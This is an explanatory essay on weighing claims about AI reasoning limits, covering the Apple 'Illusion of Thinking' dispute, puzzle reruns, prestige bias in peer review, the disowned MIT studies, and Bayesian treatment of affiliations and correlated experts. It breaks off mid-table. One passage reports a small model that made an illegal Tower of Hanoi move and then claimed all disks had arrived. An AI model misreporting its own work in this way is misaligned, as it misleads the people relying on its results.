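Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, originally listed Claude Opus as co-author of his reply to Apple's paper. In the current version, he says the model did most of the writing and deserved to be first author, but that the preprint site's rules don't allow it. Many people shared the reply as a refutation. According to The Decoder, Lawsen then explained that he had written it as a joke. In *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, Kellogg (2025) quotes him as saying an AI researcher had told him that real conference submissions were often no better.

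The joke included real objections, such as the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but it also contained a serious error. Lawsen and Claude had assumed that a model must write out the full list of moves again at every step of Tower of Hanoi. Models would then reach the token limit at six or seven disks, very close to where Apple's researchers had seen them begin to fail, so the limit seemed to explain the failures. Without that assumption, models would reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks, so it doesn't explain failures at eight. In the corrected version, Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, but he doesn't test this.

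A reader judging by affiliation could have dismissed the reply too, because one of its authors was a product of Anthropic, whose model had done badly in Apple's tests. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus complained that people were still sharing the reply after its errors had come out. He had reason to be annoyed, but the reply was right that six pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat, even though Lawsen meant it as a joke.

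### What the reruns found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each setting. The team works at a robotics centre of the Spanish National Research Council. In the team's version of Tower of Hanoi, Gemini gave a fixed number of moves at a time, and each new request started from the position it had reached. This meant that it could not run out of space for its answer and had less reason to stop partway through a long list.

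Gemini still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at only four. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops. This is the best evidence that the original failures weren't caused only by the length of the answer. It doesn't rule out that small errors accumulated, because Gemini still had to get every move right across all the requests.

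River Crossing gave very different results. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. This takes 197 crossings but is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back each time, so no actor ever leaves their agent. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and Gemini did worst with five pairs, the most for which the puzzle can be solved.

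Gemini also had little trouble with two-seat boats, which can take at most three pairs across. Most of the models in Apple's study had failed with three pairs and two seats, so that failure was probably a weakness of those models and not of reasoning models in general.

Google's charity, Google.org, partly funded the Spanish study, and the team says it had no influence on the work. Bias towards Google would not explain why the study reports that Gemini failed at Tower of Hanoi, though a suspicious reader might still discount the good results for Gemini.

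Some models also make mistakes without refusing anything. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, began listing moves for seven disks and made an illegal one at move 23 of 127. Its answer ended at move 63 with the statement that all the disks had arrived. Such a small model is poor evidence about larger ones, but it didn't fail because it ran out of room for its answer.

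### What about 2026 models?

The most direct way to update "The Illusion of Thinking" would be to give 2026 models the same prompts, still without tools, and count their mistakes. ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments, is a rough equivalent because it also requires long sequences of moves. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7% on it, which makes it hard to believe that such models can't plan once a puzzle becomes long or unfamiliar, though it doesn't prove that Astra could write out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake.

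In June 2025 Marcus also cited, in support of Apple's paper, the finding that models scored zero on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. GPT-5.2 later scored 33% on those problems, so the zero was not a lasting limit.

### From eight disks to a general limit

Readers took several different claims from the paper, and the puzzles don't support them all equally well.

| Claim | Who made it | Support from the puzzles |
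|---|---|---|
| Several reasoning models from early 2025 mostly failed at Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, without tools | Shojaee and colleagues | Strong, since Gemini failed at about the same size |
| Current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" | Shojaee and colleagues | Weak, since it rests on four puzzles and a few models |
| Language models are not a direct route to AGI that could transform society for the good | Marcus | Very weak without further evidence |

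Apple's researchers were more careful than many of their readers. They wrote that current approaches "may" face barriers and described the puzzles as "a narrow slice" of reasoning tasks. But Iman Mirzadeh, who led the work with Shojaee, told Marcus that the models' process was "not logical and intelligent". The models' wrong moves and shorter reasoning are not enough to establish that claim.

"The Illusion of Thinking" meets none of Chan's conditions for a good argument that models have a fundamental limit. Such an argument would need to rest on a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, not a few toy examples. It would also need to explain why the limit matters for what models already do well, such as writing code, and why researchers won't find a way around it.

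Even a correct proof can be misread. In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer can't compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Networks with more layers can compute it easily, so anyone who took the result as a limit on neural networks in general was wrong.

Marcus has a better argument about reliability. A customer who sees a model solve the puzzle with six disks might reasonably expect it to manage eight, and can only find out that it can't by testing it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model for important work, whether or not it ever leads to AGI. The paper provides good evidence for this more modest claim.

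### One success against many failures

To say that a model can't solve a puzzle is to make a claim about every reasonable way of asking it to. A single correct solution refutes that claim, provided that someone has checked the moves and the model had no forbidden help. A failure shows only that the model didn't solve the puzzle under the conditions of the test.

Those conditions are part of what researchers call elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, token budget and effort they use to get a model's best performance. Apple's data show how much a single setting can matter. R1 failed at Blocks World with only four blocks when the team ran it at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next token. At the normal setting, which allows some randomness, R1 solved 44% of the four-block puzzles, and its accuracy didn't collapse until 30 blocks. A team that had tested R1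 only at temperature zero might have reported that the model couldn't rearrange four blocks.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do some task. If it can, a team testing it has a probability e of finding this out. After the team reports a failure, the probability that the model can do the task is

(1 − e) / (2 − e).

For a team with one prompt and a small budget, e might be 0.4, and the probability falls from 50% to 37.5%. For a team with months to spend and expert knowledge of the model, e might be 0.95, and the probability falls to about 5%. Both teams report the same failure, but the second team's report is much stronger evidence. If either team finds a solution that a program can verify, its budget no longer matters.

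A success can also mislead people. A model might have memorised the answer, or a company might publish its one success out of a thousand attempts. One success also can't refute the claim that a model is unreliable. R1, for example, solved Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but in only 18% of attempts.

The wording of a claim about limits therefore matters. In June the introduction to "The Illusion of Thinking" described accuracy as "collapsing to zero", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025). The later version has "near-zero". The difference is trivial for a customer who needs reliable answers, but decisive for the claim that a model can't do something at all.

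### When resources and access matter

A team's resources matter most when it reports that a model failed and concludes that no one could have made it succeed. To support that conclusion, the team needs to have used the strongest models, tried many prompts, allowed enough tokens, and read the outputs to see whether the model was making mistakes or refusing to try.

Apple's wealth did not give it special access to its competitors' models. The researchers had the same kind of access to Claude and o3-mini as paying customers, and they acknowledge that this limited what they could examine. They used Claude and the DeepSeek models for most experiments because these models show their reasoning, while OpenAI's don't. That was sensible for a study of reasoning, but the team may not have tested the strongest models available. The Spanish team's rerun suggests that a university group with a modest budget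 could have run much the same study.

A frontier developer could examine the parts of its model's reasoning that customers can't see, test unreleased versions, or train the model on similar puzzles to see whether the weakness goes away. If Anthropic reported that Claude still failed with eight disks after months of such work, that would be much better evidence of a limit than Apple's 25 attempts. The finding would still apply only to the models and methods Anthropic had tried.

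Resources matter much less for finding faults in a test. Chan read Claude's answers and found that it was giving up, and critics needed only a known mathematical result to spot the impossible River Crossing puzzles.

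## Does a famous institution's name make a paper more reliable?

Some readers believed "The Illusion of Thinking" because it came from Apple. A famous name can have this effect even when nobody has money at stake, so prestige should be considered separately from conflict of interest. The name might be good evidence, since Google and MIT reject most job applicants and colleagues may catch mistakes before a paper goes out. But it might also lead readers to trust a paper more than they should. Experiments have found that names influence expert reviewers, though there is much less evidence on whether papers from famous institutions are more often right.

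### What reviewers do when they see the names

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report an experiment at a computer-science conference on web search and data mining in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, and only one group could see the authors' names and institutions. Two reviewers from each group scored each of the 500 papers. Tomkins and colleagues used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, then checked whether the other reviewers favoured certain authors more than quality would explain.

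| Feature of the paper | Effect on the odds of a favourable review when names are visible |
|---|---|
| An author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | × 2.10 |
| A famous author (at least 100 papers, three of them at this conference) | × 1.63 |
| An author at one of the top 50 universities for computer science | × 1.58 |
| Mostly academic authors | × 1.07 (could easily be chance) |

If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable review, having an author at Google would raise that to about 41%. Reviewers favoured a few well-known universities and companies, but they had no clear preference for universities over companies in general (last row).

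The experiment has weaknesses. Reviewers chose which papers they wanted to read, and those who could see the names were somewhat more likely to pick papers from top institutions, so they may have started out more interested in those papers. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) argues that this kind of test can falsely detect bias half of the time or more. This could happen, for example, if Google's papers really are better. Reviewers who couldn't see names agreed only weakly with each other (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a poor measure of quality. The analysis could then credit Google's name with some of the quality that those scores missed.

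In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by giving every reviewer the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The table covers those whose invitation named no author and who then saw one author's name, or none, on the paper.

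| Name on the paper | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These differences are very large for an identical text, but they measure the effect of a person's fame, not an institution's. Reviewers may react less strongly to Stanford's name than to a Nobel laureate's.

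An older experiment, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, did change the institution. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published papers by prestigious authors and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and obscure institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But reviewers are so inconsistent that some of the papers would probably have failed under their original names. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent papers to two committees, the results suggested that 36% to 62% of accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. At that rate, three to six of the nine would have failed anyway.

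Other studies have found weaker effects. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who could or couldn't see the authors' names. Hiding the names made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those at middling ones did better with their names showing. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports the finding in its title. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on this subject are few and can reach incompatible conclusions. Famous names can sway experts a lot, but how much probably varies by field and by whether the name belongs to a person or an institution.

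### When it makes sense to trust a name

A preference for famous names isn't necessarily a mistake. If papers from one institution are better on average, a reviewer who knows that her own reading is unreliable should take the average into account. Under standard assumptions about random error, her best estimate of a paper's quality is

estimate = r × (her own score) + (1 − r) × (average for papers from that institution).

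The correlation between two independent reviewers' scores estimates the reliability of a single review. At WSDM it was 0.38, so a reviewer's best estimate of what a paper deserves gives her own score a weight of 0.38 and the average for papers from the same source a weight of 0.62. Suppose papers from a famous laboratory deserve 6 out of 10 on average and other papers deserve 5. If she gives a paper 5, her best estimate is 5.6 if it comes from the laboratory and 5.0 if it comes from elsewhere. Giving the laboratory's paper a higher score for the same text would be unfair to the other authors but more accurate.

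This argument works only if the laboratory's papers really are better, and by about as much as the reviewer thinks. It also justifies counting the name only once. If four reviewers each give the name a weight of 62%, it also has a weight of 62% in the average of their estimates. But four independent readings together have a reliability of about 0.71, so the name should get a weight of only 29%. A newspaper reader who trusts a paper because it comes from MIT, and trusts it more because a journal accepted it, may likewise be counting MIT's name twice if the name also impressed the journal's reviewers.

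In the Nobel experiment, reviewers who saw Smith's name gave higher ratings even to the paper's organisation and its figures and tables, which they could judge for themselves. This suggests that they did more than use his name to make a sensible guess about things they couldn't see, such as whether the authors had handled the data honestly. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences judgments of others.

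The AI conference ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018, which provides some indirect evidence on whether seeing names helps reviewers make better decisions. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021), an analysis of 5,027 submissions, found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. Papers rejected before the change were later cited more than those rejected afterwards, so reviewers seem to have become better at spotting weak papers. If the names had mainly been useful information, hiding them should have made decisions worse. But citations are a rough measure of quality, and the analysis attributes the improvement to a reduction in biases other than prestige. Information Matters' article of the same title (2022) adds that reviewers disagreed more once they couldn't see names, though their earlier agreement is little evidence of good judgement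 if it came from recognising the same names.

### Can other researchers repeat the work?

Reviewers' opinions are only a proxy for whether a paper's results hold up. A first step in checking the results is to see whether the paper gives enough information for others to repeat the work. The clearest comparison between companies and universities covers 325 empirical papers from the AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, published between 2013 and 2016. Academics alone wrote 268 and company researchers alone wrote only 10, so the comparison combines those 10 with 47 collaborations, most of which involved companies.

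| What the paper provided | Academic authors only | Company papers and collaborations |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 61% | 40% |
| Details of the hardware | 30% | 14% |
| Code for the method | 9% | 5% |
| Code for the experiment | 6% | 5% |

The academic papers did better than the company papers on 15 of the 16 items checked and tied on the other. Only three of those differences were statistically significant, including the ones for training data and hardware, and none of the three overall reproducibility scores differed significantly. With so few company papers, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate gap. Academics documented their work somewhat better in this comparison, but that doesn't show that their findings were more often correct.

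In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published AI research. They report at least partly reproducing 86% of the articles that shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone. How well the code was documented didn't matter. They grouped these results by what the original researchers had shared, not by where they worked.

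A rough calculation combines the two sets of figures by assuming that nobody can reproduce a paper without its data and that everyone who shares code also shares data. On those assumptions, about 25% of the academic papers from 2013 to 2016 would be at least partly reproducible, compared with 16% of the others. This gap of nine percentage points between types of institution is much smaller than the 53-point gap between papers with and without code, among those that share data. A link to the code is therefore a better guide to whether others can repeat a study than the authors' employer is.

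These findings are weak evidence about today's frontier developers. Microsoft and IBM accounted for about half of the company papers and collaborations, and many claims in 2026 concern models that no outsider could afford to train again. A reproducible result can also be wrong, since repeating a flawed experiment gives the same flawed answer. There is no good evidence that either universities or frontier developers publish more reliable research on AI progress.

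### The materials study that MIT disowned

Two papers that circulated under MIT's name in 2024 and 2025 show how much credibility an institution's reputation can add to an unchecked claim. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint titled "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described an American company with over 1,000 researchers, some of whom had begun using an AI tool. Toner-Rodgers claimed that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

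The claim spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that *The Economist* and the *Wall Street Journal* cited it, two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it. Yet it had not been peer reviewed, and few readers could check data from inside a company.

MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025, after people there raised concerns. In May, it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint site to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT professors he had thanked in a footnote, said nobody should rely on the findings.

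MIT has not said publicly what went wrong with the data, citing student privacy laws. It referred to "misconduct" without describing it. A blog post, *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, calls the preprint fraudulent, which goes further than MIT's public finding. As the only author, Toner-Rodgers was responsible for the paper's claims. MIT had judged his promise when it admitted him as a student, but it had not assessed this data set in doing so.

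MIT's name also had some value here, because a university with a reputation to protect has a reason to investigate, and MIT eventually told the public not to trust the paper. But that took six months, and MIT said it acted partly because the paper had become so prominent. A weak preprint that fewer people noticed might never have received a correction.

### Where did 95% come from?

The second paper, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), gave the opposite impression of AI. Published in August 2025 and associated with a project on AI agents at the MIT Media Lab, it reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, called it an academic study and said it had been credited with wiping a trillion dollars from the value of AI stocks. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025),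 investors were also reacting to remarks by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and they took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, though it wasn't quite that.

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, couldn't find the evidence behind the number. In a post titled *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he writes that the report is based on interviews with people from 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences, but gives no details of who they were or how they answered the question about returns. The report describes its figures as only "directionally accurate".

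The closest thing to a source for the 95% is a set of figures on AI tools built for a particular company's work. Out of every 100 organisations, 60 had considered such tools, 20 had tried a pilot and 5 had put one into use. If the 95% comes from these figures, it includes as failures the 80 organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, 5 succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots would be 75%. The other 15 may still have had some return, because in the report, a tool counted as successful only if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit. For general-purpose chatbots, about 83% of pilots led to use.

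Critics also suspected a conflict of interest. The report attributes the failures to tools that don't remember or learn, and recommends AI agents that do. NANDA was developing a standard for connecting such agents, and the newsletter AI Realist argues that the report was framed to promote that standard. The newsletter still considers the report's method sound, apart from significant limitations.

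The fault here is different from the one in the materials study. Werbach showed that the report doesn't support its headline number, and he asked NANDA to release the data or retract the report. But nobody has shown that the interviews were invented, or that most companies were making money from AI. The report's authors are primarily responsible for the fault. Fortune (2025) named Aditya Challapally as the lead author and a research contributor to NANDA, while Werbach identified him as a scientist at Microsoft and found it unclear how much MIT faculty had been involved. Journalists who called it an "MIT study" therefore gave readers a poor idea even of who had written it.

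Werbach thinks AI sceptics accepted the number because it confirmed what they already suspected. Enthusiasts had the same reason to welcome the 44% from the materials study. Within a year, both sides of the argument about AI had gained authority from MIT's name, though the university had vouched for neither figure.

### What an institution vouches for

A document with a university's or company's name on it usually reflects only the opinion of the people who wrote it, though readers often treat it as the institution's.

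| Document | Usual checks before release | Who stands behind the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Basic screening by the website, but no peer review | The authors |
| Working paper | Limited review, if any | The authors |
| Peer-reviewed article | An editor and a few outside experts, who rarely see the raw data | The authors, while the journal vouches for the review |
| Official statement or report | Whatever the institution requires | The institution |

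The Nobel experiment went through several of these stages. The University of Graz first issued it as a working paper, with a cover note saying that such papers "receive only limited review" and don't represent the faculty's opinions. Chapman University, where Smith and Inoua worked, also put it in its own series. Both universities' names were on the paper from the start, but it had no outside check until it was peer reviewed for publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

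In the materials case, MIT gave its official position only in the statement disowning the paper. The preprint's author was a student there. The NANDA report is harder to classify because it carried the name of an MIT project and looked like an institutional publication.

The same distinctions apply to companies. Anthropic is responsible for what it writes in a system card, and a false statement there could damage the whole company. It doesn't take the same responsibility for a preprint by three of its engineers. Companies may check their employees' papers more closely than universities do, but Google's review of sensitive topics showed that the purpose may be to protect the company. Approval from a company's lawyers is no evidence that an experiment was sound.

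## How far should an affiliation move your estimate?

An institution's name shows little about what anyone has checked, but a reader who can't check a claim herself still has to decide how much to believe it. Bayes' rule turns her guesses about the speaker into a number. In its odds form,

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the speaker's report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The speaker's employer matters only to the extent that it changes one of those two probabilities.

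### The same report from two companies

In a hypothetical example, a reader gives a 30% chance to the claim that a certain kind of AI model can't keep a month-long project on track. Then a company reports that it tested such models and found this limit. The company might sell a competing technology and gain if people believe in the limit, or it might sell the models itself and lose if they do.

| | Company that gains | Company that loses |
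|---|---|---|
| Chance of the report if the limit is real | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of the report if it isn't | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 8 |
| Reader's probability afterwards | 0.46 | 0.77 |

A company would usually keep quiet about a real limit in its own product, but it would almost never report one that doesn't exist, so a limit it does report deserves attention. A competitor's report deserves some belief too, because even a biased company is more likely to find a limit that exists than one that doesn't.

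These inputs are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. It depends first on what the reader believed before.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.10 | Starting from 0.30 | Starting from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The chance of a false report matters just as much and is harder to guess. If the seller would report a non-existent limit 10% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio drops to 4 and the reader's probability to 0.63. At 20%, the seller's report is no stronger evidence than the competitor's. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, so a reader should try several values and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

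If the competitor would report the limit whether or not it existed, the ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate would stay at 0.30. The estimate should fall below 0.30 only if the competitor were more likely to report the limit when it didn't exist.

Silence can be evidence too. If the reader knows that the competitor ran the tests and published nothing, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, and her probability falls to about 0.13. The seller's silence would lower her probability only to 0.21, since the seller had a reason to keep quiet anyway.

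### What counts as a statement against interest?

The seller's report is a statement against interest, and people tend to believe such statements. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research in which company managers seemed more credible, at least for a while, after warning of poor future earnings. A speaker who knows this can admit a small fault to win trust for a larger claim. The admission is good evidence of the fault but much weaker evidence for the speaker's other claims.

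A claim can also go against a company's interest with one audience and serve it with another. A frontier developer gives up a selling point when it tells investors that its model can't do a researcher's job, but telling a regulator the same thing makes the model sound safe to release. Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers appeared in a risk report, where a limit is reassuring. It would therefore be a mistake to give that statement a ratio of 8 because the company was admitting a weakness.

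The same test applies to academics. A professor known for arguing that language models can't plan may hurt her reputation by reporting that one can, but the result could also help her win a grant to study the dangers of AI that plans.

### When the evidence makes the speaker irrelevant

An affiliation matters less once the reader can see the evidence for herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, explains why in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007). In one example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener sensibly believes the geologist and doubts the teenager. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage. But when two people with the same credentials offer a good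 argument and a bad one, learning about their credentials doesn't reduce the difference in how believable they are.

Statisticians call this screening off, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with a lawn sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Once she knows that the sprinkler is running, she should say 90%, and the fact that it is night tells her nothing more. Night made the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Experts' beliefs are similarly connected to the truth by way of the evidence they have seen, so for someone who has all of that evidence,

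P(claim | evidence, expert's belief) = P(claim | evidence).

In the invented example, an independent team might rerun the test on the same models and publish every prompt and answer. If the failures it finds are nine times as likely when the limit is real as when it isn't, the reader's estimate goes from 0.30 to 0.79. This holds whether she first heard of the limit from the competitor or from the seller, because the original report was only indirect evidence of what she can now see. If she kept her earlier adjustment and also multiplied the odds by 9, she would count the same test twice and reach 0.89 or 0.97.

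This assumes the original company knew nothing relevant that the rerun leaves out. If it had also tested other models, those results would be further evidence. For "The Illusion of Thinking", the assumption was nearly true, since Apple's researchers tested models that anyone could pay to use.

### When screening off fails

Private data are the clearest exception. Anthropic's automation index is based on internal records that outsiders can't read, so readers have to ask who compiled the index and what the company gains from it.

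A reader may also be unable to tell a good rerun from a bad one. Suppose a sound rerun supports the claim with probability 0.9 if the limit is real and 0.1 if it isn't, while a botched one supports it half of the time either way. If half of all reruns are botched, the ratio falls from 9 to 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.3, and her estimate rises only to 0.50. The first report, treated as separate evidence, would then raise it further, to 0.67 if it came from the competitor and to 0.89 if it came from the seller. She also has to consider the affiliations of the people who did the rerun when deciding whether to trust them.

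Yudkowsky concedes that authority never becomes completely worthless. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and may judge a step by an intuition that took thirty years to develop. In a comment under the essay, he says the advice fails for global warming, because the subject involves so many observations that someone who checks them alone will do worse than someone who picks an authority to trust.

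An early commenter objected that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, because refuting the stated argument doesn't address the real one. An engineer may cite a public benchmark when she was really convinced by watching unreleased models improve for a year, and a professor may cite a theorem when her doubts come from remembering the last three waves of hype.

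Another commenter thought in 2024 that many people now trust authority too little. Popular cranks are good at pointing out apparent flaws to an audience that overestimates its own understanding. A reader who follows nine steps of a ten-step argument can easily miss the one that fails. That seems right, and it limits how well most people can evaluate a technical dispute about AI. Most people can't judge whether a puzzle measures reasoning, even though almost anyone can count the illegal moves in a solution.

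### A hundred colleagues are not a hundred witnesses

When hundreds of a company's employees agree, or most professors do, how much their agreement should count depends on how likely they are to make the same mistake.

Imagine that n people each estimate the year in which AI agents will be able to manage month-long projects. Their errors all have the same variance V, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of their average is then V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of k independent people would have a variance of V / k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

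k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 people with a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number of independent opinions is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 5. Asking another 900 of their colleagues would barely help, because this number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 here.

| People asked | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
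| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The formula assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985) treat the problem more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and also find that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

Nobody knows the correlation among the staff of OpenAI or among sceptical professors, and 0.2 is only an example. But the formula shows why adding a second kind of institution helps more than adding people from the first. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty people from one company count as 4.6 independent ones. Adding fifty more from the same company raises the total to 4.8, whereas adding fifty from a university whose errors were unrelated to the company's would raise it to 9.3. The real gain would be smaller, since both groups read the same papers and test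 the same models.

A reader who has no idea how correlated her sources are, and wants the best result she can guarantee in the worst case, may have to ignore most of them. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) prove that when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, she should use a single source. In more complicated decisions she should combine several, but the number she needs has a limit that depends only on the decision. Few readers need to be this cautious, because they usually have some idea of who talks to whom. But the proof shows that a large number of experts doesn't by itself guarantee a better result.

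### Can a dependent opinion still count?

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who rely on someone else's opinion may still add evidence of their own. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses her objection using the example of a logic exam. A cheating student sees that Beth and Chad have written the same answer, and knows that Chad copied it from Beth. If Chad copied blindly, his answer adds no evidence. But if he first checked Beth's reasoning, or at least made sure that she was good at logic, Lackey calls his dependence autonomous and thinks his agreement deserves some weight.

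Suppose Beth answers five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly, and Chad would correct half of her mistakes without changing any of her right answers.

| How Chad reached the same answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| Copied blindly | 0.83 |
| Copied, but would have caught half of Beth's mistakes | 0.91 |
| Worked alone and is as good as Beth | 0.96 |

Lackey is right that copied opinions can count, though for less than independent ones. Barnett accepts this and proposes a test that covers all three cases: a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. By this test, Chad's check adds something because he might have disagreed.

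Barnett's test also applies to people who have never met. He imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman who tells it from the head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say male and she says female, a bystander should think the two about equally likely. If a thousand researchers all correctly extend METR's trend line for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, their agreement shows only where the line leads. One economist who reaches the same date from the cost of chips and electricity would add more than another thousand researchers extending the same line.

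Variety may also help because groups with a wider range of perspectives can challenge a false hypothesis from more directions and so are less likely to accept it, according to *Value of independence between experts*. A forecast that has survived criticism from chip engineers, economists and professors therefore deserves more trust than one that has only been popular inside a company.

### How doctors treat industry money

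Experiments in medicine show how experts respond to a speaker's interests. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. The team randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, including its size, its length and whether it was blinded, and whether the summary named the funder as a drug company, named it as the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named no funder.

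The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials. But they trusted company-funded trials less, even when they were large and well designed, and trusted NIH-funded trials most. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, this concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding.

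If the summary had contained everything relevant, knowing who funded the research would have added nothing, and the doctors would have been wrong to consider it. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a blog post on the website of NEJM, which published the study, defends the doctors by arguing that the summary didn't contain everything relevant. A company can, for example, switch to a different measure of success after seeing the data, which wouldn't show in a summary and might not show in the full article.

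The blog post has the better argument, given the measured bias in sponsored drug trials. Still, the experiment can't show whether the doctors discounted by the right amount, because the drugs didn't exist and nobody could check whether they worked.

Other doctors reacted less. In a randomised trial with Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), naming an industry funder made no clear difference to how credible or relevant they found a study of a fictitious antipsychotic drug. They were more critical when the result was positive, regardless of who funded the study. Psychiatrists with more research experience found the study less credible, while those who saw drug-company representatives or received company money found it more credible. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), also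 found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. Doctors don't consistently discount industry-funded research, even though their profession has argued about industry money for decades.

### When disclosure made advice worse

Declaring an interest is supposed to let the audience correct for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with 147 students, who acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read the advice and guessed the value. Estimators were paid for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Among the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses, only one group was told about this incentive.

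The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
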